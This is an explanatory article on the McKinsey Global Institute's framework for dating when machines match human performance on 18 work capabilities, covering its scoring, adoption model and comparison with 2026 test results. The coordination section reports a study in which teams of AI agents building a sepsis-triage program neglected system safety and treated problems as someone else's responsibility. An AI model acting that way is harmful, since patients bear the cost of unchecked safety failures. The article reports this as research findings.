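# McKinsey Global Institute timelines for machines matching human performance on 18 capabilities

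## What are the 18 capabilities, and how does MGI score work and machines against them?

The McKinsey Global Institute (MGI) is the economics research arm of the management consultancy McKinsey. Its January 2017 report on automation, *A future that works*, split the abilities that work requires into 18 capabilities, including creativity, fine motor skills and understanding natural language. The report estimated when machines would match a typical worker on each capability, and when they would match the best quarter of workers. By June 2023, when MGI published *The economic potential of generative AI*, systems that produce text, images and code had spread widely. MGI surveyed experts again on 11 of the 18 capabilities, and many of the dates moved earlier.

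MGI was founded in 1990. McKinsey's partners pay for all of its work, and no business or government commissions it, according to *Agents, robots, and us* (Yee, Madgavkar and colleagues, 2025), a later MGI report on automation. Those partners run a firm that sells advice on AI, partly through a unit called QuantumBlack. MGI's research is closely related to that advice. *Four fundamentals of workplace automation* (Chui, Manyika and Miremadi, 2015), an early article from the same research programme, estimated that the benefits of automating business processes are three to ten times the cost, and urged executives to work out where and how much to invest. This commercial interest matters wherever a number depends on the judgement of MGI's staff, as many do in this framework, though it doesn't make the ratings wrong.

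In its 2017 report, MGI studied how quickly automation would reach the workplace and how it would affect employment and productivity. It estimated that automation would bring an extra 0.8 to 1.4 percent of productivity growth a year worldwide. In the 2023 report, MGI mainly tried to estimate the value of generative AI for business, and the revised capability dates were one input to that estimate.

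### Why activities and not occupations

Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne's *The future of employment* (2013) assigned each occupation a single probability of computerisation. MGI's researchers thought the occupation was the wrong unit. Chui and colleagues argued that very few jobs disappear entirely, and gave the example of bank tellers, whose job changed when cash machines arrived. They estimated that the technology of 2015 could take over fewer than 5 percent of US occupations entirely, but at least 30 percent of the activities in about 60 percent of occupations, a difference that a single score per occupation cannot show. Even chief executives spent more than 20 percent of their time on activities a machine could do, such as reviewing status reports.

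MGI took its list of activities from O*NET, a database of occupations sponsored by the US Department of Labor. O*NET includes "detailed work activities", which are short statements of things people do at work. The file that lists them, the *DWA Reference*, has 2,087 entries. Each entry belongs to one broader activity, which belongs to one still broader heading. For example, "Advise others on health and safety issues" ends up under "Providing Consultation and Advice to Others". Each entry also connects to several more specific task statements. Many occupations contain the same activity, so MGI needs to score it only once.

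Chui and colleagues were already using the framework in November 2015, with roughly 2,000 activities from about 800 occupations and the same 18 capabilities. They sorted the capabilities into three groups (social, cognitive and physical), while the 2017 report has five. The list therefore predates the large language models that MGI later used it to assess. The name of the pattern recognition capability reflects that period, since it includes the term "supervised learning", which means training a system on labelled examples and was the dominant kind of machine learning at the time.

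### The list

| Group | Capability | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Sensory | Sensory perception | Taking in the surroundings through sight, hearing, touch or sensors, and combining the signals |
| Cognitive | Recognising known patterns and categories | Sorting things into classes learned beforehand |
| | Generating novel patterns and categories | Finding classes that nobody supplied, such as a new hypothesis |
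| | Logical reasoning and problem solving | Working through a problem in an organised way, using its context |
| | Optimisation and planning | Finding the best course of action under constraints |
| | Creativity | Producing new ideas or new combinations of ideas |
| | Information retrieval | Searching many sources and bringing the results together |
| | Coordination with multiple agents | Working with other people or machines on a group activity |
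| | Output articulation and presentation | Presenting results in forms other than language, such as charts |
| Natural language | Natural-language generation | Speaking and writing |
| | Natural-language understanding | Following speech and writing |
| Social and emotional | Social and emotional sensing | Noticing what state another person is in |
| | Social and emotional reasoning | Drawing conclusions from that state and choosing a response |
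| | Social and emotional output | Delivering the response in a fitting tone or manner |
| Physical | Fine motor skills and dexterity | Handling objects with the hands or a gripper |
| | Gross motor skills | Lifting and moving objects with larger movements |
| | Navigation | Finding a route through an environment |
| | Mobility | Physically moving across floors, stairs or rough ground |

Some adjacent capabilities on this list are easy to confuse. A satellite navigation unit can plan a route but can't move itself, so it has navigation without mobility. A remote-controlled car has only mobility, because a person steers it. The three social capabilities are stages of one exchange, as when a nurse notices that a patient is frightened, works out why, and says something calming.

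### One scale for jobs and machines

MGI scores every activity on every capability from 0 to 3. A score of 0 means the activity does not need the capability, and 1 means it needs a level below the human median. A score of 2 means it needs median human performance, roughly what a typical worker can do on business-related tasks, and 3 means it needs performance in the top quartile of the global labour pool.

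MGI describes the levels for each capability in the appendix to its 2017 report. For natural-language understanding, level 1 is following structured commands accurately, with little other comprehension. Level 2 is a moderate grasp of conversation, including some nuance, and level 3 is a high and accurate grasp of nuanced human exchanges. For fine motor skills, level 1 is handling simple objects, level 2 is handling more complex and delicate ones, and level 3 is full human dexterity and sensitivity.

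Machines get a score on the same scale, which is what makes the comparison possible. MGI rates the best technology that anyone has demonstrated, and Chui and colleagues were explicit that a research project counts as well as a commercial product. An activity then passes the test only if technology reaches the necessary level on every capability that the activity needs. Write $r_{ak}$ for the level that activity $a$ needs on capability $k$, $t_k$ for the level technology has reached, and $h_a$ for the hours people spend on the activity. The share of working time that machines could take over is then

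$$P = \frac{\sum_a h_a \cdot \mathbf{1}[\,t_k \ge r_{ak} \text{ for every } k\,]}{\sum_a h_a}$$

where the bracket counts as 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it fails. MGI's name for $P$ is technical automation potential: the share of working time that goes on activities existing technology could perform if somebody adapted and integrated it, whatever the cost. How much work companies really automate by a given year is a separate and much smaller number, which MGI models with further assumptions about cost and delay.

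Chui and colleagues put the automation potential at 45 percent for the United States in 2015. McKinsey Global Institute's *Harnessing automation for a future that works*, the web summary of the 2017 report, puts it at about half for the whole world. The 2023 figure was 60 to 70 percent of employees' time, and in 2025 Yee and colleagues estimated about 57 percent of US work hours. These figures are not directly comparable because the countries and, at least in part, the methods differ, so the drop from 2023 to 2025 is not evidence that machines got worse.

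Because the rule works by thresholds, the total can jump when one capability moves up one level. In 2015 Chui and colleagues calculated that if machines reached the human median in understanding natural language, and nothing else changed, another 13 percent of US work activities would become automatable, raising the total from 45 to 58 percent. The date for a single capability can therefore greatly affect MGI's results.

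### How the activities got their scores

Rating about 2,100 activities on 18 capabilities takes nearly 38,000 ratings, which MGI assigned with an algorithm instead of asking experts for each one. Staff drew up keywords with help from experts, and the algorithm scored each activity by the keywords in its title. Staff then reviewed the results and corrected anomalies by hand. In at least the 2015 version, the researchers also changed the level of capability an occupation needs if its work takes place in unpredictable settings.

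MGI's standard example is the retail salesperson. Chui and colleagues listed five of the job's activities: greeting customers, answering questions about products and services, cleaning and maintaining work areas, demonstrating product features, and processing sales. Greeting customers well requires using language and reading their mood. Cleaning requires almost no language, but it requires perception, mobility and reasonably good dexterity. Processing a sale mostly involves retrieving information and recognising items.

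Suppose, with made-up numbers, that processing sales fills 25 percent of the salesperson's week and answering questions fills 30 percent. Suppose too that technology already meets every requirement for processing sales and all but one for answering questions. The missing one is natural-language understanding, which is needed at level 2, while machines are at level 1. The automation potential from these two activities is then 25 percent. When machines reach level 2, it immediately rises to 55 percent, although nothing has changed in the shop. The salesperson still has a job, because the cleaning, greeting and demonstrations remain.

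### How well the scoring holds up

The titles are the weakest part. An algorithm given only "Advise others on health and safety issues" cannot distinguish advice to wear gloves from advice on the pressure limits of a chemical reactor. O*NET's file of detailed work activities has identifiers and titles but no difficulty ratings. O*NET does rate how much of an ability a job needs, but only for whole occupations, the unit MGI was trying to avoid. Manual correction presumably caught the absurd scores, but it is much less likely to have caught a plausible 2 that should have been a 3. Under the threshold rule, that difference determines whether the hours count.

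Each level also merges many separate skills. Chui and colleagues wrote in 2015 that machines could often already match or exceed the median level that work required. One of their examples was Quill, a program from the company Narrative Science that turned raw data into written reports that readers would have taken for human work. But writing up figures is a small part of what people do with language, and Quill could not have written a condolence letter or talked a customer out of cancelling an order. It reached median performance in natural-language generation for some activities but not others, and a single score can't show that difference. Chui and colleagues also reported that Amazon's warehouse robots filled orders about four times faster than the company's previous system, which tells us little about how the robots compared with a median worker.

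Two activities with identical scores can also differ greatly in how reliable a machine must be before it would be sensible to hand over the work. A shop assistant who gives a wrong answer about a product one time in twenty is tolerable, but a pharmacist who gets doses wrong that often is dangerous. Chui and colleagues mentioned reliability in their definition of demonstrated technology, and some of the level descriptions include accuracy, but the standard is set for each capability rather than for each job.

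The top of the scale is low as well. Level 3 means the best quarter of all workers, and there is nothing above it. A surgeon's hands and a competent watch repairer's would both score 3 on dexterity, and so would the hands of a great many people who could do neither job. A machine at the "top quartile" has passed a fairly ordinary person with some talent, which falls well short of matching specialists in their own field. (Knowledge of the field has no line of its own among the 18, either.)

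MGI acknowledges in its 2017 appendix that the ratings are simplifications. They may be good enough for its main purpose, estimating a total across a whole economy, because scores that are too high for some activities can offset scores that are too low for others. But if titles systematically hide difficulty, which seems likely, the errors won't fully cancel out. The required levels will then be too low on average, and the automation potential too high. Offsetting errors also don't help anyone who wants to use the score for a single activity or the date for a single capability.

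The 18 capabilities are also probably not all distinct. MGI published the correlations between them, and those among the three social and emotional capabilities range from 80 to 89 percent. If these are ordinary correlation coefficients, an activity's score on one of the three accounts for roughly 64 to 79 percent of the variation in another. Some of this overlap must be real, because work that involves noticing distress usually involves responding to it. Some may come from the scoring method, since a keyword such as "counsel" could plausibly raise all three scores at once.

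The distinction between the three social and emotional capabilities is still worth keeping for machines, because engineers won't necessarily achieve them together just because jobs demand them together. A system could read a face accurately and still respond badly. But an activity can be automated only when machines meet its requirements on every capability, so the last of the three to be achieved will usually determine when socially demanding work becomes automatable, and the other two dates will add little. Any count of capabilities ("machines match people on so many of the 18") is also close to meaningless, because MGI counts sight, hearing and touch as one capability but dealing with another person's feelings as three.

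## How does a capability date become a forecast of automated work?

A date for one capability isn't yet a forecast about any piece of work. Because an activity passes MGI's test only when machines are good enough on every capability it needs, the slowest capability sets the date. Write $T_k(r)$ for the year in which machines reach level $r$ on capability $k$, with $r_{ak}$ as before for the level that activity $a$ needs. The activity becomes technically feasible in the year

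$$T_a = \max_{k:\, r_{ak}>0} T_k(r_{ak}),$$

which is the latest date among the capabilities it needs. Faster progress on any of the others leaves $T_a$ where it was.

In MGI's 2017 estimates, natural-language understanding was often the slowest capability. MGI found that it held back 18 percent of activities in the earliest scenario, which uses the fastest plausible value for every estimate, and 40 percent in the latest, which uses the slowest. An earlier date for language could therefore bring forward automation across a large part of the economy, though each activity would still have to wait for its next-slowest capability.

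The 2023 figures look consistent with this rule. Technical automation potential rose from about half of working hours to 60 to 70 percent, but the rise was very uneven. The share of hours that technology could take over went from 16 to 49 percent for managing people, but hardly changed for physical work in predictable settings, such as packing on a production line. Managing people is mostly talking, so higher language scores made many of those hours automatable at once, while language was rarely what kept packing work from being automated.

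### From feasible to automated

MGI forecasts adoption from technical potential by passing each activity through four stages, and it runs the model with fast and slow settings for each stage.

| Stage | What has to happen | Fast setting | Slow setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical feasibility | Machines reach the required level on every capability | Earliest capability dates | Latest capability dates |
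| Solution development | Somebody turns the technology into a working product | 1 year on average | 9 years on average |
| Cost parity | The product becomes as cheap as the worker | Hardware starts at 20% of the world's highest wage for the activity, software at 0% | Hardware starts at 70%, software at 20% |
| Diffusion | Employers take it up | Half of adoption after about 5 years | Half of adoption after about 16 years |

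Solution development is the work of turning a demonstration into something a company can use. A model that can understand a customer's complaint still needs access to the order system, rules about refunds and a way to pass hard cases to a person.

Cost parity depends on local pay. MGI assumes that hardware gets 16 percent cheaper each year and software 5.3 percent cheaper. Let $c_0$ be the starting cost and $w$ the local wage, both as fractions of the world's highest wage for the activity, and let $d$ be the yearly fall in cost. If wages stay flat, parity arrives after

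$$n = \frac{\ln(c_0/w)}{-\ln(1-d)}$$

years, or immediately if $c_0$ is already at or below $w$. Suppose a country pays a tenth of the highest wage, so $w = 0.1$. Hardware that starts at 20 percent of the highest wage reaches parity in about 4 years, and hardware that starts at 70 percent takes about 11. If wages in that country rise, parity comes sooner.

These settings have two slightly odd consequences. In the best-paid country, machines cost less than workers from the day the product exists, even in the slow scenario, because no starting cost is above 70 percent of the wage there. The model therefore has no period in which rich-country employers wait for an expensive early machine to get cheaper. In the low-wage country above, software that starts at 20 percent of the top wage takes nearly 13 years to reach parity, longer than the most expensive hardware. This is because the model has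 software prices falling very slowly, even though software costs little to copy.

MGI illustrates the stages with truck driving. Once a self-driving system works, someone still has to turn it into a product, and fleets have to buy it. The product also has to cost less than a driver, so adoption can begin years earlier where drivers are well paid.

### The diffusion curve

For the last stage MGI uses the Bass model, which the marketing scholar Frank Bass published in 1969 to predict sales of new consumer goods:

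$$\frac{f(t)}{1-F(t)} = p + qF(t)$$

Here $t$ is the number of years since adoption began, $F(t)$ is the share of eventual adoption that has happened by then, and $f(t)$ is the rate of new adoption, as a share per year. The left side is therefore the rate of adoption among those who have not yet adopted. The constant $p$ is the rate at which they adopt without copying anybody, for instance because of advertising. The constant $q$ measures imitation, which has a larger effect as adoption spreads. When $q$ is much larger than $p$, $F(t)$ follows an S-shaped curve with a slow start, a steep middle and a flat end.

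Solving the equation with $F(0)=0$ gives the time to half of eventual adoption:

$$t_{1/2} = \frac{\ln(2 + q/p)}{p+q}$$

MGI's 2023 report estimates that adoption takes eight to 27 years from its start to its plateau, based on how earlier technologies spread. The table below shows two curves that roughly match those timings, if the plateau means 90 percent of eventual adoption. The fast curve uses $p = 0.02$ and $q = 0.7$, and the slow one uses $p = 0.009$ and $q = 0.187$. These constants are illustrative, not MGI's published values.

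| Years since adoption began | Fast curve | Slow curve |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 1% |
| 3 | 18% | 4% |
| 4 | 32% | 5% |
| 5 | 50% | 7% |
| 8 | 90% | 15% |
| 16 | about 100% | 50% |
| 27 | about 100% | 90% |

### A worked example

Here is an illustration for a single activity, say answering customers' questions in a high-wage country. Assume that natural-language understanding at the median level is the last capability missing, and that the software is cheaper than the worker as soon as it exists. MGI's earliest date for that capability was 2027 in the 2017 report and 2023 in the later one. With the fast settings, the year of half adoption is

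$$2027 + 1 + 5 = 2033$$

on the older date and

$$2023 + 1 + 5 = 2029$$

on the newer one. Moving the capability four years earlier moves adoption four years earlier.

Suppose that the activity also needs social and emotional reasoning, because many of the customers are upset, and that machines won't reach the required level until 2030 (a made-up date). Half adoption then comes in 2036 whether machines reach the required language level in 2023 or in 2027.

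Development and diffusion can matter more than the capability date. If language understanding arrives in 2023 but these stages take their slow values of 9 and 16 years, half adoption comes in $2023 + 9 + 16 = 2048$. That is 19 years later than the fast settings give for the same capability date, while MGI's 2023 report moved the earliest language date by only four years.

### The dates that came out

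In 2017 MGI expected companies to have automated half of all work activities by about 2055, give or take 20 years. Its 2023 report restated that earlier result as a range from 2035 to 2070 with a midpoint of 2053, and gave a new range from 2030 to 2060 with a midpoint of 2045. The early end moved five years, the late end ten and the midpoint eight. (Twenty years after 2055 is 2075, not 2070, so the original "give or take" was presumably a rounded figure.)

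These ranges have no probabilities attached. The early scenario sets every parameter to its fastest value and the late scenario sets every parameter to its slowest. Either combination would be very unlikely if the parameters were independent, but they probably aren't, because a surge in investment would both shorten development and lower costs. The midpoint is halfway between the two scenarios' dates, and there's no reason to treat it as the most likely year.

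A rough calculation shows where the 2030 date comes from. If 60 to 70 percent of work hours could already technically be automated in 2023, automating half of all hours means automating about 71 to 83 percent of the feasible ones. On the fast curve above, that takes six to seven years. Adding one year for development gives 2030 or 2031. The calculation leaves out low-wage countries, which would delay the date, and further gains in capability, which would bring it forward. Still, it suggests that the early scenario depends mainly on companies adopting the technology extremely fast, and hardly at all on better AI than existed in 2023.

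### What the dates leave out

MGI's forecast covers only the activities that people do now. If companies automate half of those by 2045, that would not necessarily mean that half of all work in 2045 is automated, because people may be doing new tasks by then.

The model also leaves out how wages respond to automation and to shortages of workers. If machines take over much of an occupation's work, pay for the remaining work could fall, which would delay cost parity for employers who hadn't yet automated. A shortage would raise pay and bring cost parity forward.

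The model estimates automated hours, not lost jobs. An employer who automates a third of a clerk's week can cut staff, handle more business with the same staff, or give the clerk other work, and the model doesn't predict which.

### Is eight years too slow?

The speed of diffusion is the parameter most open to dispute. MGI allows at least eight years from first adoption to plateau, but generative AI may spread faster than the technologies behind that figure, because employees can start using it in a browser without waiting for anyone to install a machine. According to the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis' *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026), more than half of businesses were paying for an AI product or service in September 2026, less than four years after the launch of ChatGPT. That estimate appears to come from the payment records of Ramp, a corporate card provider whose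 customers are probably keener on new software than the average firm.

MGI replies that its range implicitly allows for regulation, investment and managers' decisions, all of which still apply to software used in a browser. It also measures adoption by the share of working time that companies have automated, so a firm that buys a subscription in an afternoon but still does nearly all its work as before adds little to the measure.

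Surveys of AI use can test both positions, but their results differ widely. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, compared three US surveys from late 2025. About 18 percent of firms used AI, 41 percent of workers used generative AI in their jobs, and 78 percent of the labour force worked at firms that used AI. Much of the gap comes from what each survey counts. Most US firms are tiny, and large firms are the heaviest users of AI. Firms with at least 250 employees make up under 1 percent of firms but employ 56 percent of workers. Since MGI counts hours of work, surveys of workers are closer to what it models than a count of firms.

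The Census Bureau's survey of firms, which Allen used for the 18 percent figure, is the best record of change over time, although its wording has changed twice. Tabarrok (2026) reports in *AI and Employment* that 3.7 percent of firms said in September 2023 that they had used AI in the previous two weeks to produce goods or services, and about 10 percent said so by late 2025. The Bureau then asked about use in any business function, and the figure rose to about 18 percent, mostly because the question had changed. On the broader wording, the share rose from 17.3 percent in mid-November 2025 to 24.6 percent in early October 2026, according to the Bureau's figures in Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. In *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, the programmer Willison (2026) calculated that the average over six surveys had reached 40.7 percent by then among firms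 with at least 250 employees. Later that month, following an executive order, the Bureau replaced "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in the question. The first two results on the new wording were 24.2 and 25.0 percent, so the change doesn't seem to have confused many respondents.

If the launch of ChatGPT in late 2022 is year zero, the fast curve above reaches 18 percent after three years, the same as the Census Bureau's share of firms. After four years it reaches 32 percent, while the Bureau's share was about 25 percent. By late 2025, 41 percent of workers had used generative AI, well above the fast curve's 18 percent. So the objection is right that generative AI has spread faster than MGI's fastest setting, at least on the loosest measure, which is whether a worker uses the technology at all.

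Measures of how much work AI does look very different. In the survey that Allen cites, only 12 percent of workers used generative AI daily. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) found that 57 percent of US firms with AI used it in three or fewer business functions, most often sales and marketing. Two-thirds of firms used it to help people with tasks, and only 2 percent reported reductions in employment. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia and found that 69 percent of firms used AI, but the executives themselves used it for an average of 1.5 hours a week. That is less than 4 percent of a 40-hour week, about the level the slow curve reaches after three years.

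Hours of use are an imperfect stand-in for hours automated, because somebody who spends ten minutes instructing an AI agent may save a day of work. If that were common, it should show up in output or staffing, but nine in ten of the executives reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. Tabarrok notes similar answers on employment in the Census Bureau's data, where 94.6 percent reported no change in the winter of 2023–24 and 95.7 percent two years later, although AI use had grown a lot in between. One sign of a larger effect comes from Bonney and colleagues, who found that firms which had put AI into more of their functions, and invested more in their operations around it, tended to have falling employment. This is a correlation, and struggling firms might be keener to automate, but it is roughly what one would expect to see first if large-scale automation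 begins only once companies reorganise their work.

The executives expect larger effects soon, but nothing close to MGI's early scenario. They predicted that over the next three years AI would raise productivity at their firms by 1.4 percent on average and cut employment by 0.7 percent. Automating half of all working hours by 2030 would mean changes many times larger, even if most of the people affected moved to other tasks. The executives could be wrong, and they answered before most of the advances of 2026, but firms' record on shorter forecasts gives little reason to think they are too cautious. In *AI Expectations and Outcomes*, a working paper that TechInformed summarised, the US Bureau of Economic Analysis compared firms' plans with what they did six months later. In the third quarter of 2023, firms expected the share using AI to grow by more than 25 percent, but it grew by 14 percent.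 By late 2025 their forecasts had become accurate, with just over 20 percent expecting to use AI within six months and just over 21 percent doing so.

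## How do the dates compare with what AI can do in 2026?

By late 2026 AI systems had far surpassed MGI's highest level on some reasoning tasks, while robots remained unreliable at much ordinary physical work. In 2023 MGI's experts reassessed 11 capabilities and expected machines to reach the human median on them by about 2030 and the top quartile before 2040. They did not reassess the physical capabilities, so the 2017 estimates are still the latest for those. The table compares these estimates with test results, mostly from 2025 and 2026.

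| Capability | Verdict on MGI's estimate |
|---|---|
| Natural-language understanding | Median in 2023 at the earliest looks about right |
| Logical reasoning and problem solving | A top-quartile date in the 2030s looks too late |
| Generating novel patterns | Probably too late, on thinner evidence |
| Sensory perception | Median by 2030 looks about right for vision |
| Creativity | Median by 2030 looks somewhat late; the top quartile can't be judged |
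| Social and emotional reasoning | Looks too late for situations described in writing |
| Social and emotional sensing and output | Can't be judged |
| Coordination with multiple agents | Can't be judged |
| Navigation | The 2017 report already put machines in the top quartile, which is fair for planning routes but generous for anything more |
| Gross motor skills | The 2017 report already put machines in the top quartile, which looks too generous |
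| Fine motor skills and mobility | Can't be judged; machines are still unreliable |

### Reasoning and novel patterns

In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof was found with Claude, the company's AI model. It is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). No mathematician had managed this in 167 years, so it goes far beyond MGI's level 3. Because MGI counts any demonstrated technology, a single result like this matters a lot. However, Alpöge guided the approach for much of the way, and solving a famous open problem shows little about how well a model handles an unclear request from a manager.

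Medical diagnosis is closer to everyday work. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, 2026) compares the company's MAI-DxO system with generalist physicians on simulated cases that involve asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83 percent of the time, while physicians with reference materials were right 36 percent of the time. On more typical emergency cases, the scores were 80 and 47 percent.

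The choice of physicians affects both gaps. A generalist would normally send the hardest cases to a specialist, so a panel of specialists would probably have done better. But even generalist physicians are a much stronger comparison group than the typical worker on MGI's scale, so a system could do worse than specialists and still deserve a 3.

Neither result is direct evidence that AI can generate novel patterns, because Riemann had already proposed the hypothesis in 1859 and a diagnosis is usually a choice among known diseases. But a long proof needs new ideas, and a system that could find them would probably be at least as good as a typical worker at spotting a new pattern in sales figures.

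### Language in real work

Yee and colleagues provide some of the most useful evidence on natural-language understanding. They describe a utility whose automated phone system used to resolve about 10 percent of inquiries. Its new AI agents handle roughly 40 percent of calls and resolve more than 80 percent of those without a person, which is about a third of all calls. The average cost per call fell by about half, and customer satisfaction rose by six percentage points. People still take the more complex and emotional calls, which fits MGI's level 2 better than level 3. McKinsey has an interest in showing successful projects, so other companies may well have done worse.

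AI can perform much worse at work than on tests. In 2025, AI reached gold-medal level at the finals of the ICPC, the top programming contest for university students. But when a regional bank used agents to modernise its software, the early results were "up to 70 percent code accuracy", and developers had to check and refine the output. Old banking software often lacks the complete description and clear test of success that come with a contest problem. The bank's agents were older than the best models of 2026, so some of the gap may have closed.

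### Perception

Vision is a weak point even for the best models. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam. The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent correctly on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8 percent when they had to be right across repeated tries and close variants of a question. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73 percent of wrong answers, and extra reasoning time helped much less with visual perception than with text.

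Small error rates add up quickly. If a model is right 97 percent of the time and its errors are independent, it gets four answers in a row right with probability $0.97^4 \approx 0.89$, and twenty in a row with probability $0.97^{20} \approx 0.54$. MGI's scale doesn't specify whether to rate a system on its best performance or its consistent performance, though consistency matters more for someone sorting parcels all day.

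Kelly and colleagues looked for easy questions that models get wrong, so their test isn't a fair sample of visual work. People make plenty of mistakes on other visual tests. In *FlowBench* (2026), people and models had to imagine objects in a scene moving, then answer questions about the result. On questions about relations, such as which object would be closer, people were right 87.2 percent of the time, against 94.2 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 89.5 percent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. On questions that depended on a distance threshold, such as how many objects would be near another, people scored 71.3 percent, GPT-6 Astra 85.6 percent and Claude Fable 5.1 80.6 percent. Many human errors came from answering as if nothing had moved. People and models answered different subsets of the questions, so the comparison is rough.

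Two other tests help show where the weakness lies, but they don't help compare models with people. *HumanSightBench* (2026) gave eight models three attempts at each of 2,876 visual items, and all eight failed every attempt on 16 percent of the items. That result predates the addition of GPT-6 Astra. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) tested 24 models and found that perception caused 53 percent of failures, while abstract reasoning caused only 5 percent. Different models also tended to fail for the same reason, so an employer can't count on a second model to catch the first one's mistakes.

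### Creativity and emotional understanding

*Divergent creativity in humans and large language models* (Bellemare-Pepin, Lespinasse and colleagues, 2026) compared models with 100,000 people on a test that asks for ten words as different in meaning as possible. GPT-4, a model from 2023, beat the human average, but the more creative half of the participants averaged higher than every model. If scores follow a bell curve, the average of the top half is at about the 79th percentile, close to MGI's threshold for the top quartile. So on this test machines had reached level 2 but not level 3. The models are old by the standards of 2026, and listing unrelated words is a small part of what a designer or copywriter does.

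Models do better still on written tests of emotional understanding. *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests* (Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro, 2025) reports that six models averaged 81 percent on five standard tests, compared with 56 percent for people in earlier studies. The tests mostly describe a situation and ask what somebody feels or what would be a good response.

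MGI is much more cautious about work that requires social and emotional capabilities. Yee and colleagues estimated in 2025 that this work makes up about 32 percent of US work hours and that machines could take over 28 percent of it (9 of the 32 points), compared with about 71 percent of the remaining hours. They point to tasks that require awareness in real time, such as a teacher reading a student's expression. A written test doesn't require that awareness, because whoever wrote it has already noticed everything that matters and put it into words. High scores are therefore good evidence of social and emotional reasoning but not of sensing, and the tests don't measure whether a machine can deliver a comforting reply in a way that comforts somebody.

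### Coordination

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared teams of AI agents with a single agent using the same model. In one task, a manager agent and eight coding agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 percent of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500, so the budget covered treatment for only 14 of the 100 test patients. Because 28 of them had sepsis, no program could meet both goals.

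Anthropic's Mythos Preview caught a share of cases about 59 percentage points lower when working in teams than when working alone. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 points or less for the two least capable. On another task, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap. Agents in teams were less likely to check the safety of the whole system, and more likely to ignore problems or treat them as somebody else's responsibility. Group chats and mutual review did not reliably help, but putting one agent in charge of safety and having the manager write a safety specification did.

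This is poor teamwork, but it may not be worse than the human median. Srinivasan and colleagues cite research on bystanders and on the *Challenger* space shuttle disaster, in which groups of people let responsibility lapse in similar ways. Their experiment can't settle whether machines coordinate as well as a typical worker, because it has no human teams and the lower catch rate partly reflects a choice to save money.

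### Physical skills

Robots have improved, but the evidence is far from a fair comparison with human workers. Google DeepMind (2026) reported in *Gemini Robotics 2.5* that a humanoid robot running its models picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96 percent success. This was a proof of concept, and one failure in 25 would be a lot on a busy line. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?*, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis (2026) had general-purpose language models control a simulated humanoid in ten tasks. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts.

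These results make MGI's 2017 ratings look odd, because MGI had already put machines in the top quartile for navigation and gross motor skills. The navigation rating is defensible if it means planning a route, which a satellite navigation unit did better than most drivers. It is harder to defend if it means getting through a cluttered stockroom, where the map is often wrong and people keep moving things. MGI seems to have moved towards the route-planning meaning. Kane (2017), in McKinsey slides on *A future that works*, listed navigation as a physical capability, but by 2025 Yee and colleagues listed it as a cognitive one.

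The 2017 rating for gross motor skills, which put machines level with the best quarter of workers, was probably too generous. A factory robot can lift more than any worker, but it is usually bolted to the floor and lifts loads from a known position, while a removal worker carries awkward furniture down narrow stairs. The best language model failed 39 of 100 attempts in 2026, which would be hard to explain if the rating had been right, although poor perception or grip may have caused some of those failures.

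The generous ratings may not have changed MGI's totals much. Work that needs lifting usually also needs mobility or dexterity, and under the threshold rule a shortfall in either can prevent machines from doing an activity. Yee and colleagues name those two as the main obstacles for humanoid robots. They add that most humanoids can work for only two to four hours per charge.

### The OECD's scale

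The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) published a similar set of nine scales in *Introducing the OECD AI Capability Indicators* (OECD, 2025). Each scale has five levels, and level 5 means fully matching human ability. More than 50 experts worked on the scales over five years, using published tests where good ones existed and their own judgement elsewhere.

The OECD placed the AI of late 2024 at level 3 for language; creativity; vision; and knowledge, learning and memory. It gave level 2 for problem solving, social interaction, critical thinking, object manipulation and robotic intelligence. Because MGI's scale stops at the top quartile of human performance, a system could score 3 out of 3 on it and still be in the middle of the OECD's scale. MGI and the OECD both rate physical and social abilities below language. The OECD's low score for problem solving looks out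 of date after the mathematics and diagnosis results of 2026. The OECD gives no dates, so its ratings can be used to check MGI's ratings but not its forecasts.

### MGI's own later estimates

In November 2025, Yee and colleagues considered 57 percent of US work hours automatable. Agents, their term for any machine that does non-physical work, account for 44 percentage points of that total, and robots for the other 13. Agents could therefore do about two-thirds of the hours that need no physical capabilities, while robots could do little more than a third of those that need them.

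The total of 57 percent is lower than the 2023 global range of 60 to 70 percent mainly because it comes from MGI's late scenario. Yee and colleagues explain in their notes that the early scenario gives 65 percent for the United States, in the middle of that range. Both scenarios describe present technology, so they presumably differ because the experts disagreed about which levels machines had already reached. The late scenario would then count only the levels reached under even the slowest estimates, and the eight-point gap would measure the experts' disagreement.

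MGI kept its basic method of scoring activities by capability, and it probably reused the 2023 dates. Yee and colleagues mention no new expert survey in their notes or glossary, and they describe the 57 percent as the "late scenario of expert estimates". Their figures are for 2024 and the report came out in late 2025, so none of the 2026 results above could have affected them.

The European study has the same limits. *How AI reshapes work and skills in Europe* (Johansson, Madgavkar and colleagues, 2026) puts the technical potential at 58 percent of hours across ten countries, with 44 points for agents and 14 for robots. This is again the late scenario for 2024. Countries range from 54 to 64 percent, mostly because their mixes of occupations and industries differ. The study assumes that employers will actually have automated 15 to 25 percent of hours by 2030.

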